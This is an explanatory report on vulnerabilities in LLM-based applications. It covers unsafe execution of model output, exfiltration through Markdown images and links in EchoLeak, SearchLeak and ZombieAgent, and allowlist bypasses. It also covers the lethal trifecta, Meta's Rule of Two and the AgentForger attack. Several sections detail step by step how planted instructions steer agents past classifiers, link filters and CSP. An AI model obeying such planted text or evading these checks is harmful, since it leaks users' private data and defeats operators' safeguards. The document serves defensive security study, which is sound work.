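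CVE-2023-29374 is a publicly disclosed vulnerability in LangChain. LangChain passed the model's reply unchecked to Python's `exec` function, which runs any program it receives. LangChain fixed this by having the model write an arithmetic expression instead and evaluating it with NumExpr, a library for numerical calculations. The idea was sound, because arithmetic needs only a tiny part of what Python can do, but NumExpr itself passed the expression to Python's evaluator. This led to a second vulnerability listing, CVE-2023-39631. NumExpr's developers later added a check on the expressions it accepts.

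A related LangChain component, PALChain, had the model write a short Python program to solve a word problem. The vulnerability CVE-2023-36258 let an attacker make PALChain run harmful commands, and LangChain then added a check that rejected programs containing certain operations. CVE-2023-44467 let attackers bypass that check, and CVE-2024-27444 let them bypass the improved version. Python has so many ways to perform the same operation that a list of forbidden ones is unlikely ever to be complete.

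Vanna.AI, a library that answers questions about a database, had a similar flaw in its charting feature. After running a query, it prompted a model for Python code to plot the results and ran whatever code the model returned. An attacker who could influence the question could therefore influence the code. JFrog, a company that sells software-security tools, disclosed the flaw in 2024 as CVE-2024-5565. Vanna responded by publishing a guide that warned that the feature could run arbitrary code and advised developers to run it in a sandbox, but the library still executed the model's output. Vanna probably could not have changed this without giving up charts written in ordinary Python, although charts described as plain data would cover many uses.

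By 2025 the code was sometimes a single field within a larger output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes CVE-2025-46725 in Langroid, another agent framework. Langroid's document-search agent wrote a query plan with one field for a calculation on a data table. Langroid passed that field to an evaluator in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, so an attacker who could get the agent to write a malicious expression there might be able to run commands on the host computer. The rest of the plan could be valid, so a format check would have passed it. Langroid fixed this by sanitising the expression by default.

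### Text that nobody meant to run

In other cases, the application never needed the model to write code. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a popular open-source agent, which it doesn't name. The agent had a tool for searching documents with a permission check. An attacker asked for such a search and included a specially formatted string in the request. The model chose the tool and copied the string into the tool's input. The tool split the string at a colon and passed the second half to `eval`, a Python function that evaluates any expression.

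The model behaved reasonably here. It received a search request, picked the search tool and passed on the search text. Programmers often use `eval` as a quick way to turn text into a data structure, but a parser that accepts only data would do this safely. The developers have since patched the flaw. Ma and colleagues point to another case, in vLLM, a program for serving models to many users (CVE-2025-9141). There the flaw was in the parser that turned a model's text into tool calls, before any tool ran.

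Template engines can fail in a similar way. They produce pages or messages by filling gaps in a fixed text, and can also evaluate expressions written between special brackets. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an agent that passed a model's whole reply to Jinja2, a Python template engine, as the template itself. An attacker who got the model to write an expression between the brackets could run operating-system commands on the server. If the agent had passed the reply as a value for one of the gaps, Jinja2 would have treated it as plain text. Separating code from data, which failed for model-written SQL, is possible here because the model did not need to write template code.

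Browsers are the most familiar example of software that can run model output. If a site displays text without escaping or removing any markup in it, a script in that text can run with the reader's access to the site. This is called cross-site scripting (XSS). In a demonstration against DeepSeek's chatbot, the attacker's prompt contained a Base64-encoded script and an instruction to decode it and return only the result. The chat page displayed the decoded text as HTML, so the script could read the user's login token. Because the script was encoded, a filter that checks the prompt for scripts would not have found it.

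An attacker gains nothing by attacking their own browser, so they have to get the prompt into someone else's chat, for example by persuading that person to paste it. If the application stores the output, the attack can reach more people, because a script in a model-written support ticket or report would run whenever a colleague opened it. Even without a script, a displayed reply can leak data through its links and images.

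### Saved objects

Programs often save an object, such as a chat message with all its settings, by turning it into text (serialisation), and later rebuild the object from that text (deserialisation). Deserialisation can be unsafe because the text can determine which kind of object the program builds and with what settings. Singh and colleagues list unsafe deserialisation and failure to encode or escape output as the two main software weaknesses behind improper output handling.

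LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved key, "lc". In a serialisation flaw, CVE-2025-68664, its functions for saving data did not escape ordinary data containing the same key. An attacker could use prompt injection to influence the fields of extra information that accompany the text of a model's reply. If such a field contained the key, LangChain saved it as ordinary data but restored it as one of its own objects. Depending on the settings, this could expose secrets such as passwords held in the program's environment variables.

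Cyata, which sells security for AI agents, reported the flaw, and LangChain fixed it in December 2025. The fix escapes the key when saving and makes loading stricter, partly by no longer reading secrets from the environment by default. The hand-off is easy to miss because LangChain both wrote the saved text and read it back, but a stranger could have shaped part of the data.

Unsafe deserialisation is common in AI software, but it often involves no model output. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found that it was among the three dominant weaknesses in GitHub's security advisories for such software, along with code injection and command injection. Many of these flaws concern the files that store models. Ma and colleagues give the example of CVE-2024-11394 in Hugging Face's Transformers library, where a malicious model file could run code as soon as the program loaded it,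 without the model generating any output.

### Addresses and other requests

Many agents can fetch web pages, and the request usually comes from the company's server. An attacker who controls the address can point it at an internal service that has no password because outsiders aren't supposed to reach it. This is called server-side request forgery, or SSRF. The model supplies only an address, which may look harmless, but the server can reach the internal service because it is inside the company's network.

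Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application called TicketOracle, in which a model could make such requests, and tried five attack scenarios on seven models. Some models were much more susceptible than others, but they conclude that the flaw itself lies in the application. A developer who switches to a cheaper model could therefore make an existing flaw easier to exploit without changing the application's code.

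They present model-driven SSRF as a scenario built by analogy with documented attacks, but there are real cases. *TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, includes two in its list of known flaws, one in LangChain and one in Quivr, an open-source assistant for searching documents.

The same tool can cause a less obvious problem if it fetches records by number from the company's own systems. An attacker can have the model retrieve somebody else's record if the receiving system doesn't check whether the user is allowed to see it. The request goes to the intended server and differs from a legitimate one only in the record number at the end of the address.

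Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe a scenario that reverses the usual order. A malicious website makes the victim's browser send a forged request to her assistant, which saves the attacker's text as a memory. No model takes part at this stage, and the text takes effect when the assistant next loads its memories.

### Tracing model output through real code

These examples show that each kind of hand-off can fail, but not how often developers leave one unchecked. Researchers have tried to find out by scanning code. A standard method is taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program to see whether it reaches a sink, an operation where untrusted data could do harm, such as a database query or shell command.

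Data is hard to trace through a model call because no line of code connects a particular word in the prompt to a particular word in the reply. According to *Sightline* (2026), existing tools either stop at the call, and so miss every flaw beyond it, or treat the whole reply as tainted. Treating the whole reply as tainted produces false alarms. For example, if a program inserts two pieces of text into a prompt and the model returns a short decision that depends only on the first, the tool will also report a flow from the second. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tries to reduce such alarms by predicting whether each inserted piece can pass through the reply to a dangerous sink. An attacker could still make a prediction wrong by planting an instruction in the second piece that causes the model to use it.

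Papers report different results for LLMSmith, an early scanner for this problem. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) lists 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, plus flaws in 17 of 51 applications. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian list 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, of which 11 received CVE numbers. The larger figures probably come from a later version of the work. LLMSmith reported any chain of function calls that led from user input to a sink, and Liu and colleagues found that this caused many false alarms on agents. They say their own tool, AgentFuzz, was 33 times as precise. Every flaw AgentFuzz reported was real, which implies that LLMSmith's precision in the same test was about 3%.

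AgentFuzz avoids false alarms by carrying out each attack. It finds the tools that lead to a sink and has a model write requests that should make the agent use them. It then runs the agent repeatedly, adjusting the request according to how close the last attempt came. Liu and colleagues tested 20 widely used open-source agents, chosen because they offered a web service and were therefore more exposed to attackers. They found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents. Seven of the affected agents had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity.

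A study by He and colleagues covered far more software in less depth. They collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a model call and a sink, and kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. Their scanner, TaintP2X, treats model output as tainted and follows it to any of 236 sink functions. It then uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to discard cases in which an attacker couldn't influence the prompt or the program already checks the output. The scanner reported 101 paths from model output to a sink, in 75 repositories. Of these, 74 led to code or command execution, 15 to files, nine to web requests, two to email and one to an SQL database.

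| Study | What it scanned | Flaws reported | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20 popular agents with web services | 34, in 14 agents | All exploited by the tool; 23 CVE numbers |
| He and colleagues | 4,772 repositories with a model call and a sink | 101 paths, in 75 repositories | 7 confirmed by developers, 5 of them fixed |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 popular agents with 998 tools | 365, in 19 agents | All reproduced by the tool |

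The last row comes from *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), whose tool looks for flaws in which data passes through several of an agent's tools before reaching a sink. Of the 365 flaws it found, 302 were of this kind. An agent might, for example, download a file with one tool, save it with a second and run it with a third. Many agents refused the more obvious attacks, so the tool repeatedly reworded them, which raised the share of attack inputs that worked from 18% to 89%. A persistent attacker could therefore reach these flaws, but a casual one would often have failed.

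These flaws affected 70% of the agents in Liu and colleagues' sample and 95% in Wu and colleagues', but only 1.6% of He and colleagues' repositories. TaintP2X missed 8 of 35 known flaws in a separate test, too few to explain a gap this large. Differences between the samples explain more of it. A repository qualified for He and colleagues' scan if its code contained a model call and a sink, even if nothing connected them, whereas the agents in the other two studies are built to connect models to tools. The higher figures are a fair warning to anyone who runs a popular open-source agent, but they shouldn't be applied to every product that calls a model.

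The seven confirmed flaws out of 101 reported paths may understate the scanner's accuracy, because developers of small projects often ignore security reports. In a breakdown of the scanner's stages on the same repositories, He and colleagues counted 78 of its 114 final reports (68%) as genuine, compared with 36% without the language model's checks. For Wu and colleagues' tool, "confirmed" means that the tool produced the harmful effect in a test. Developers might not regard the same behaviour as a flaw, as ServiceNow's reply to AppOmni shows.

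All of these studies examined open-source software, because their tools need the source code. Companies' private applications may be more or less secure, and nobody has published a comparable scan of them.

### The share of published flaws that need a model

Ma and colleagues searched three public databases and collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a site that pays rewards for finding flaws in AI software. Five researchers read the reports and worked out how each attack proceeded. Only 116 of the vulnerabilities related to language models, and only 41 required a model to take part in the attack.

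Of the vulnerabilities in these components, 1.4% needed a model. Ma and colleagues note a similar result for an earlier collection, where 11 of 1,229 did. Most flaws in AI software are apparently ordinary ones, such as a web address that lets someone read the wrong file. This is some evidence against the common claim that the typical vulnerability in an AI product arises when model output reaches other software. But the share is low partly because the researchers counted many components that do more than run language models. Among the 116 flaws related to language models, the share was 35%. These databases also mostly cover shared libraries, while many hand-offs of model output happen in the code that companies write around those libraries.

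Of the 41 flaws, 20 involved running code or expressions that the model wrote. Seven involved database queries, and another seven involved tools that the model chose or whose inputs it wrote. Four involved displaying output, and three involved parsing it. Just over half were rated "critical", the highest severity. Ma and colleagues say this is well above the rate for other vulnerabilities, though their paper gives two different figures for the gap. A high rate is to be expected, since nearly half of the 41 flaws allow arbitrary code to run, which is about the worst thing that can happen to a server.

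They also tested whether AI coding agents could repair these flaws. They combined five repair agents with four models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, and tested each patch separately for security and for whether the software still worked. Success rates averaged 10.8 percentage points lower than for conventional vulnerabilities. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the agent repaired no flaws in at least one of three categories: queries, tool actions and displayed output. Each of those categories contained only four to seven flaws, so the zeros are weaker evidence than they may seem.

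On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only one of the two sets of tests. An agent can easily make a database chatbot safe by stopping it from running queries, or keep it working by leaving the vulnerability in place. A good patch must let the model write queries but limit the data they can reach, and the vulnerable code often doesn't specify what each user should be allowed to see.

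## Data that leaks through links and images in the output

The email assistant's draft can leak data through an image. In Markdown, the formatting notation that many chat products use, an image is a short description followed by a web address. The browser requests that address to load the image, and the server commonly logs the whole address. Suppose the caterer has planted an instruction to include an image from her website, with her competitors' prices added to the end of the address. If the assistant follows it, the prices reach her log as soon as the draft appears on the user's screen, though the user might notice a broken image.

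A link leaks data in the same way, but only when someone clicks it. In both cases, the display software treats the address as formatting. That is reasonable for an ordinary web page, whose author chose the addresses without knowing the reader's secrets, but a model writes the addresses in an assistant's answer after reading both private data and text from strangers.

Other software can make the request too. The security company PromptArmor points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch previews of the links in a message, so a link that an agent posts there can leak data without anyone clicking it. An agent with a browsing tool can also request the address itself, in which case its answer need not contain anything suspicious.

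In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested that last case by asking an agent running on a small open model, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to summarise malicious web pages. The attacker could put instructions in the page's body or in its title and description, which the agent's software loaded automatically. Across 480 runs the agent sent out private data about 89% of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The researchers had placed the secret in plain view in the context and given the model only a minimal system prompt, so the 89% is a poor guide to commercial products. The 95% should matter more widely, because checking only the answer can't detect a request made before it.

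### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using her mailbox, files and chat history. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of an AI security company, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data by sending her one email. The vulnerability is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the email got past each of Microsoft's safeguards.

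The first was a classifier meant to catch planted instructions before they reached the model. The researchers worded the email as a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI system. The classifier let it through. The classifier could work reliably only if text aimed at a model looked different from text aimed at a person.

Next, the email had to come up in a search. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked, but guessed that it split long emails into passages and compared each with the user's question. They therefore repeated the same instructions under many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, so that each passage carried the whole attack and could match a different kind of question. Splitting helped the attacker here, although it had weakened the planted documents in Nie and colleagues' tests.

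Retrieval then placed the email in the same context as internal documents. This was safe only if the classifier had removed every hostile message.

The email contained instructions for its reader to put the most sensitive information available in a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which outside text makes a model use data from inside the organisation. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, with compliance given as the reason, so Copilot didn't cite it in its answer.

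Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual form, in which the address directly follows the link's text. Markdown also lets an author put the address on a separate line and refer to it by a label, and the filter missed links written this way. The attacker could instruct the model, in the email, to use this form. The same trick worked for images, which didn't require the user to click.

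The last safeguard was the Content Security Policy (CSP), which a website sends to the browser to limit the domains from which each kind of content can load. Copilot's policy allowed images from a list of mostly Microsoft domains, so the browser blocked image requests to the attacker's server. Ravia says that the browser also wouldn't follow a redirect, because it expected an image. The researchers therefore needed a server on an allowed domain that would fetch an outside address itself.

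The researchers found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation first. A Microsoft Teams service required no invitation. The browser requested the image from that service, which then requested the attacker's address with the stolen data in it. The policy restricted which servers the browser could contact, but it didn't stop an allowed server from passing the data on.

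Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in certain contexts, and that Copilot now strips label-style links and embedded images from outside content. Stripping them should help when the attacker supplies a finished link, but a model can also build a link from a plain-language description.

Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, and public disclosure followed on 11 June. Microsoft says the vulnerability affected no customers, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that attackers used it.

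The claim that EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind needs qualifying. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, says he reported a zero-click leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source or restricted what an attacker could take. Although EchoLeak is described as "zero-click", the victim still had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email.

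### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak* (2026), from the data-security vendor Varonis, describes a different attack on Copilot's data a year later. It used a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, which Microsoft tracked as CVE-2026-42824 and has patched. As in the earlier case, the attack ended with a Microsoft service fetching an attacker's address. Unlike the earlier attack, SearchLeak needed one click but no planted email.

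1. The attacker sends a link to Copilot's real search page, with instructions in the part of the address that normally holds a search query. Because the link leads to a Microsoft domain, filters that judge links by their domain don't block it.
2. The victim clicks. Copilot treats the query as instructions, searches her mailbox and writes an image address that contains the title of one of her emails.
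3. The browser displays the answer as it arrives and requests the image.
4. Copilot finishes writing, and a safeguard wraps the answer in a code block so that the browser will show any markup as plain text. The request has already gone.
5. The request goes to Bing's image search, which the page's CSP allows. Bing fetches the image from the attacker's server in order to analyse it, and the email's title arrives as part of the address.

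The safeguard in the fourth step would have worked if the browser had waited for a complete answer. Varonis recommends neutralising markup as it is displayed instead of afterwards. An email's subject line can be valuable by itself because some services put login codes there.

Ravia's 2025 post had listed the image domains Copilot allowed, including bing.com. Whatever Microsoft changed about the Teams service after EchoLeak, it apparently still allowed at least one domain with a service that would fetch a URL supplied by an outsider. Varonis demonstrated the attack and doesn't report that anyone used it against a customer.

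### Trusted domains that pass data on

OpenAI had a similar problem with Bing. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI added a link check to ChatGPT in December 2023. Tenable concluded from experiments that the check considered the domain's reputation, any subdomain and parameters in the address, and the conversation so far. The check always passed links to bing.com.

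Bing's search results, however, use tracking links, which are bing.com addresses that redirect to the actual site. Tenable's researchers got Bing to index their test pages and then used the tracking links for those pages. The check approved the Bing address, and the redirect led to the researchers' server. Their attack on ChatGPT's memories used this flaw to get data out. Tenable doesn't say whether OpenAI has fixed it.

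Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, records several more allowed domains that attackers could use.

| Product | Allowed domain | How data could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | An old Salesforce content domain | The registration had expired, and researchers registered the domain themselves |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | webhook.site | Anyone can create an address there that records the requests it receives |
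| Superhuman, January 2026 | docs.google.com | Google Forms saves data that arrives as part of an address |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's own programming interface | The planted instructions included the attacker's account key, so the agent uploaded files to her account |

The Cowork case used an upload instead of a link, but the allowlist failed for the same reason. A domain is safe to allow only if no service on it will forward data to a stranger or store it where a stranger can read it. The developer who writes the list often doesn't run those services and may not hear when one changes. Salesforce's entry was presumably correct until the domain's registration lapsed. Salesforce and Superhuman issued fixes.

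Domain lists still help. In Lan and colleagues' tests, restricting domains and examining redirect chains worked considerably better than adding defences to the prompt. With a list in place, the attacker has to find a suitable service on it, which takes more effort than using her own server.

### One address per character

A stricter rule is to stop the model from composing addresses at all. The security company Radware reports in *ZombieAgent* that OpenAI did this by limiting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as given. ChatGPT would then refuse a planted instruction to add a password to the end of an address.

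Radware got around the rule with an email containing 37 ready-made URLs, one for each letter, each digit and the space. When the user asked ChatGPT to perform a task in her Gmail account, it read the email and followed the instructions in it. It found private information and spelled it out by opening the matching URLs in turn. This complied with the rule because ChatGPT never altered a URL. The attacker could reconstruct the text from the requests that reached their server. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so a policy in the user's browser could not have stopped them.

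Rehberger had already described the idea in 2023. Tenable also used one address per letter, because nobody can alter a Bing tracking link to hold new data.

The number of addresses limits how much such a scheme can leak per request. Opening one of *N* addresses can convey up to log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, the limit is about 5.2 bits per request. A random six-digit login code has a million possible values, so it contains about 19.9 bits.

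| Addresses available | Most bits per request | Fewest requests for a six-digit code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 |

To send the code in four requests using 36 addresses, the model would have to convert it into another number system. Spelling it out takes six requests, which is hardly an obstacle. The exact-address rule does slow down larger thefts. Spelling out a 3,000-character email would take 3,000 requests, whereas an agent free to compose addresses could put long stretches of the email into each one.

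The attacker also needs the characters in the right order. Rehberger notes that requests can arrive out of sequence, and that a browser may reuse a stored copy of a page, which would hide repeated letters. Radware solved these problems by supplying a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. Ten positions, each with 36 possible characters, require 360 addresses. Each request then conveys up to log₂ 360, or 8.5 bits, of which 3.3 identify the position and 5.2 the character.

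Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in one session. This would hamper an attack that relies on a short list of addresses, but Radware's numbered version never needs to repeat one. Leaking a six-digit code would require 60 addresses, ten for each position, and the agent would open six of them once each.

Splitting data across several requests also helps an attacker avoid filters that inspect one request at a time. When Lan and colleagues split a secret this way, their measure of leakage per request fell by 73%, and the data got past simple filters of this kind.

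Radware also made the leak persist by planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI prevented ChatGPT from using its memory feature in a chat after it had used a connector, such as the link to Gmail, and from opening an attacker's URLs from a memory. But ChatGPT could still read a memory first and use a connector afterwards. The researchers put instructions in a file, and when the user shared it, ChatGPT saved a memory telling it to read a particular email before every reply. The email supplied the URLs, so the memory didn't have to contain any. In another demonstration, ChatGPT leaked contacts' email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious email to each contact.

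Radware first reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 and sent OpenAI an improved version of the attack three days later. It claims a 100% success rate for the improved version but doesn't give the number of trials. Radware says OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Its findings, published in January 2026, describe demonstrations rather than attacks on real users.

### Opening only public addresses

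Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) set out a different test. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations. An agent may open an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise the system directs the agent to try another site or warns the user. An address that a model has just composed from someone's private data is unlikely to be in the crawler's records.

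OpenAI says it doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites because redirects can lead from a trusted site to an untrusted one, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Its own rule covers only leaks through the address itself, and OpenAI says the rule doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy.

This rule may already have been in force when the ZombieAgent attack worked, or it may have been part of the fix. OpenAI doesn't say when the rule took effect, and Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed in December. Embrace The Red dates the newer checks to around August 2025, before Radware's report.

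In either case, the rule limits creating new addresses more than choosing among existing ones. Embrace The Red points out that 36 pages already in OpenAI's index would be enough to spell out letters and digits, and that any fairly large blog probably has them. According to the blog, OpenAI's technical paper also acknowledges this. Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement but not a complete solution. The attacker now has to get the pages indexed in advance, on a site whose logs she can read.

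An agent could still leak data even if it were allowed to open only one address. If an attacker instructed it to open that address only if the mailbox mentions a merger, the attacker would learn one bit, which could be very valuable. To prevent this completely, a developer would have to stop private data from influencing which pages the agent opens, but then the agent couldn't look up the hotel named in its user's booking email.

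Anthropic's Claude had a similar gap in a similar rule. Willison explains that Claude's web fetching tool could open addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, as well as links inside pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 he described how Ayush Paul had exploited Claude's ability to follow those links. Paul's site told Claude that it had to identify its user by browsing an alphabetical directory one letter at a time. Each page led to further links, which the site generated as needed, and this nesting kept the letters in order. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

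Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches, so Claude can no longer use it to browse from one page to the next. Willison had noticed another weakness in the developer version in September 2025. That tool accepted any web address in a "user message", but developers often paste emails and documents into those messages, so it could accept an address from a stranger as if the user had supplied it.

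### Every program that displays the answer

A check on addresses protects only the products that use it. Embrace The Red says that OpenAI's original check was missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS, and warns that developers inside a company may not know such a check exists. OpenAI says it now applies its newer check to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations.

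The program that makes the request may also be outside the assistant. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let an agent email its own user without asking for approval. The message went only to the person who owned the data, but it could contain images from outside websites, and opening it sent requests to those sites. The agent could also obtain OneDrive download links that work without a further login. An attacker who received one of these links could download the whole file.

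## Product features that are safe alone and unsafe together

The Copilot Cowork leak resulted from a combination of features: emails to the agent's own user, outside images in messages, and download links that need no further login. Each has an ordinary use, so a reviewer considering it alone would have had a good reason to approve it.

### Counting combinations

A product with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Reviewing twelve features individually takes 12 reviews, but those features form 66 pairs and 220 triples. A thirteenth feature adds one individual review, 12 pairs and 66 triples. If the order in which data passes between features also matters, the original twelve form 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples.

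Most combinations are harmless, because many features never exchange data. The counts are therefore an upper limit on the reviewing work, not an estimate of the number of faults. The harder problem is that a new feature can change what older ones can access, so an approval can go out of date even though nobody has changed the feature it covers.

Summarising a PDF is unlikely to leak data in a product that can't contact outside websites. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack on Notion 3.0 that Abi Raghuram reported a day after the product's release. Hidden text in a PDF instructed Notion's agent to collect client names and revenue figures, put them in a web address, and pass the address to the search tool. The tool accepted full addresses as well as search terms, so it could send the data out, and anyone reviewing the PDF feature would have needed to know this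 to see the danger.

A reviewer can sort features by what they contribute to an attack instead of checking every combination. Suppose four of the twelve features read private data, four bring in text from strangers, and four can send data out. Then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of the 220 possible sets of three contain one of each, and one more sending feature would add another 16. The reviewer only needs to ask whether each feature has each of these three abilities, which takes 36 questions, and then check whether all three abilities can occur together.

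### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination of three features in an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data to an attacker. Willison argues that an attacker can easily use prompt injection to exploit an agent that has all three.

He also explains why fixing individual products doesn't solve the problem. Vendors have usually responded to reports of data theft by closing the specific route the data took. But users increasingly combine tools themselves through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to assistants. One vendor may supply the tool that reads private files and another the tool that fetches web pages, and neither controls the combination. A single tool can also have all three abilities. GitHub's official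 MCP server could read both private code repositories and public issues that anyone could file, and it could publish pull requests (proposed code changes).

In the email assistant example, the mailbox supplies two parts of the trifecta because it holds both the user's private messages and messages from strangers. The third part, a way to send data out, is present if the assistant can send mail. Developers might miss that it can also be present when the assistant only writes drafts, because the browser that displays a draft can leak data by loading an image.

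Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part to remove. OpenAI took this approach in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. The mode limits outgoing requests that could carry private data, although planted instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode sacrifices some functionality and is meant for people at elevated risk. Willison approves of the design but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

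### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta describes what makes data theft possible. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a wider version of it into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrusted input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

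Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Meta says an agent should not act autonomously if its task needs all three properties. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must use another reliable check.

Meta's own example is an email agent, which makes the rule easy to apply to the catering quotations.

| Properties kept | Meta's restriction on the agent | Effect on the catering task |
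|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | It can't read a quotation from an unfamiliar caterer |
| A and C | It has no sensitive data or systems | It can't search the mailbox |
| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | It can compare quotations, but the user must check the reply |

Only the last version works. The email assistant is already supposed to work this way, since the user decides whether to send the draft. To comply in practice, the developer would have to stop the draft from loading outside images, and another team probably owns that feature.

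The restriction to trusted senders is also weaker than it looks. A close friend may forward a message that a stranger wrote, so the program would need to check who wrote each part of the text as well as who sent it.

Meta allows an agent to switch between configurations during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files. Any instruction it picked up on the web would still be in its context, but it could not send out what it found in the files.

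The rule depends on sessions being separate, and Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context. Saved memories weaken that separation, as in Tenable's memory attack on ChatGPT. Meta doesn't specify whether saving a memory counts as changing state. If a developer decides that it doesn't, an agent could read a malicious page and save a memory in one session, then load that memory in a later session with access to private files and email. The developer might then count only two properties in the later session, overlooking that the memory is untrusted text.

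### Harms without data theft

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, writing as simonw (2025), welcomed Meta's rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, and an agent with tools can do worse things than leak data. On reflection, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe, though that pair can cause harm even when the agent has no access to private data.

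Suppose a company's agent reads public comments about its products and posts replies. A planted comment could make it announce a false product recall, causing damage even though the agent read nothing confidential. Meta could answer that the company's public account is itself a sensitive system, so the agent had all three properties. But that reading makes the rule much stricter, because most things worth protecting from unwanted changes would count as sensitive, and an agent that reads strangers' text could do little without approval.

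An agent that can neither send data nor change anything can still mislead its user. If a caterer plants text that makes the agent's summary understate her price, the user may hire her on that basis. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answers, mistakes by the agent or excessive privileges, among other problems.

Human approval also works only if the person approving notices dangerous actions. Willison reports an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says its automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of these actions, but it published the figures while making that reviewer the default for most of its coding plans, so it had a reason to want this result. Developers approving a long series of commands may also pay less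 attention than someone checking a single email to a caterer. Still, the result is a serious problem for any design that assumes people have considered an action when they click to approve it.

### A link that built an agent

In June 2026, Zenity Labs, the research team of an AI security company, reported an attack on OpenAI's Workspace Agents. Employees can build these agents by describing them in a chat, connect them to services such as Outlook and Slack, and schedule them to run. The attack, which Zenity Labs calls AgentForger, combined several parts of the agent builder, each of which relied on an assumption that was reasonable on its own.

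| Feature | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| A link that opens the builder with a prompt | The user chose to start with that prompt |
| A builder that changes settings on request | The account's owner wrote the request |
| Connectors that stay authorised | The user's earlier consent covers the new agent |
| A preview that runs the agent | The user has reviewed the agent she is testing |
| A schedule | The user wants the task repeated |

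An attacker emailed the victim a link to the real ChatGPT site with a prompt in the URL. The victim had to be logged in, with access to Workspace Agents and at least one connected service. When she clicked the link, the page submitted the prompt without waiting for her to read it. The agent builder then created an agent, attached the services she had already authorised, and changed Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask". It published the agent and ran a preview, which acted on her real accounts under the new setting.

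The prompt also set up staggered hourly schedules so that the agent ran every five minutes. On each run, it checked the victim's inbox for instructions from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results. A single click had installed the agent, which kept taking instructions even after the victim closed the page.

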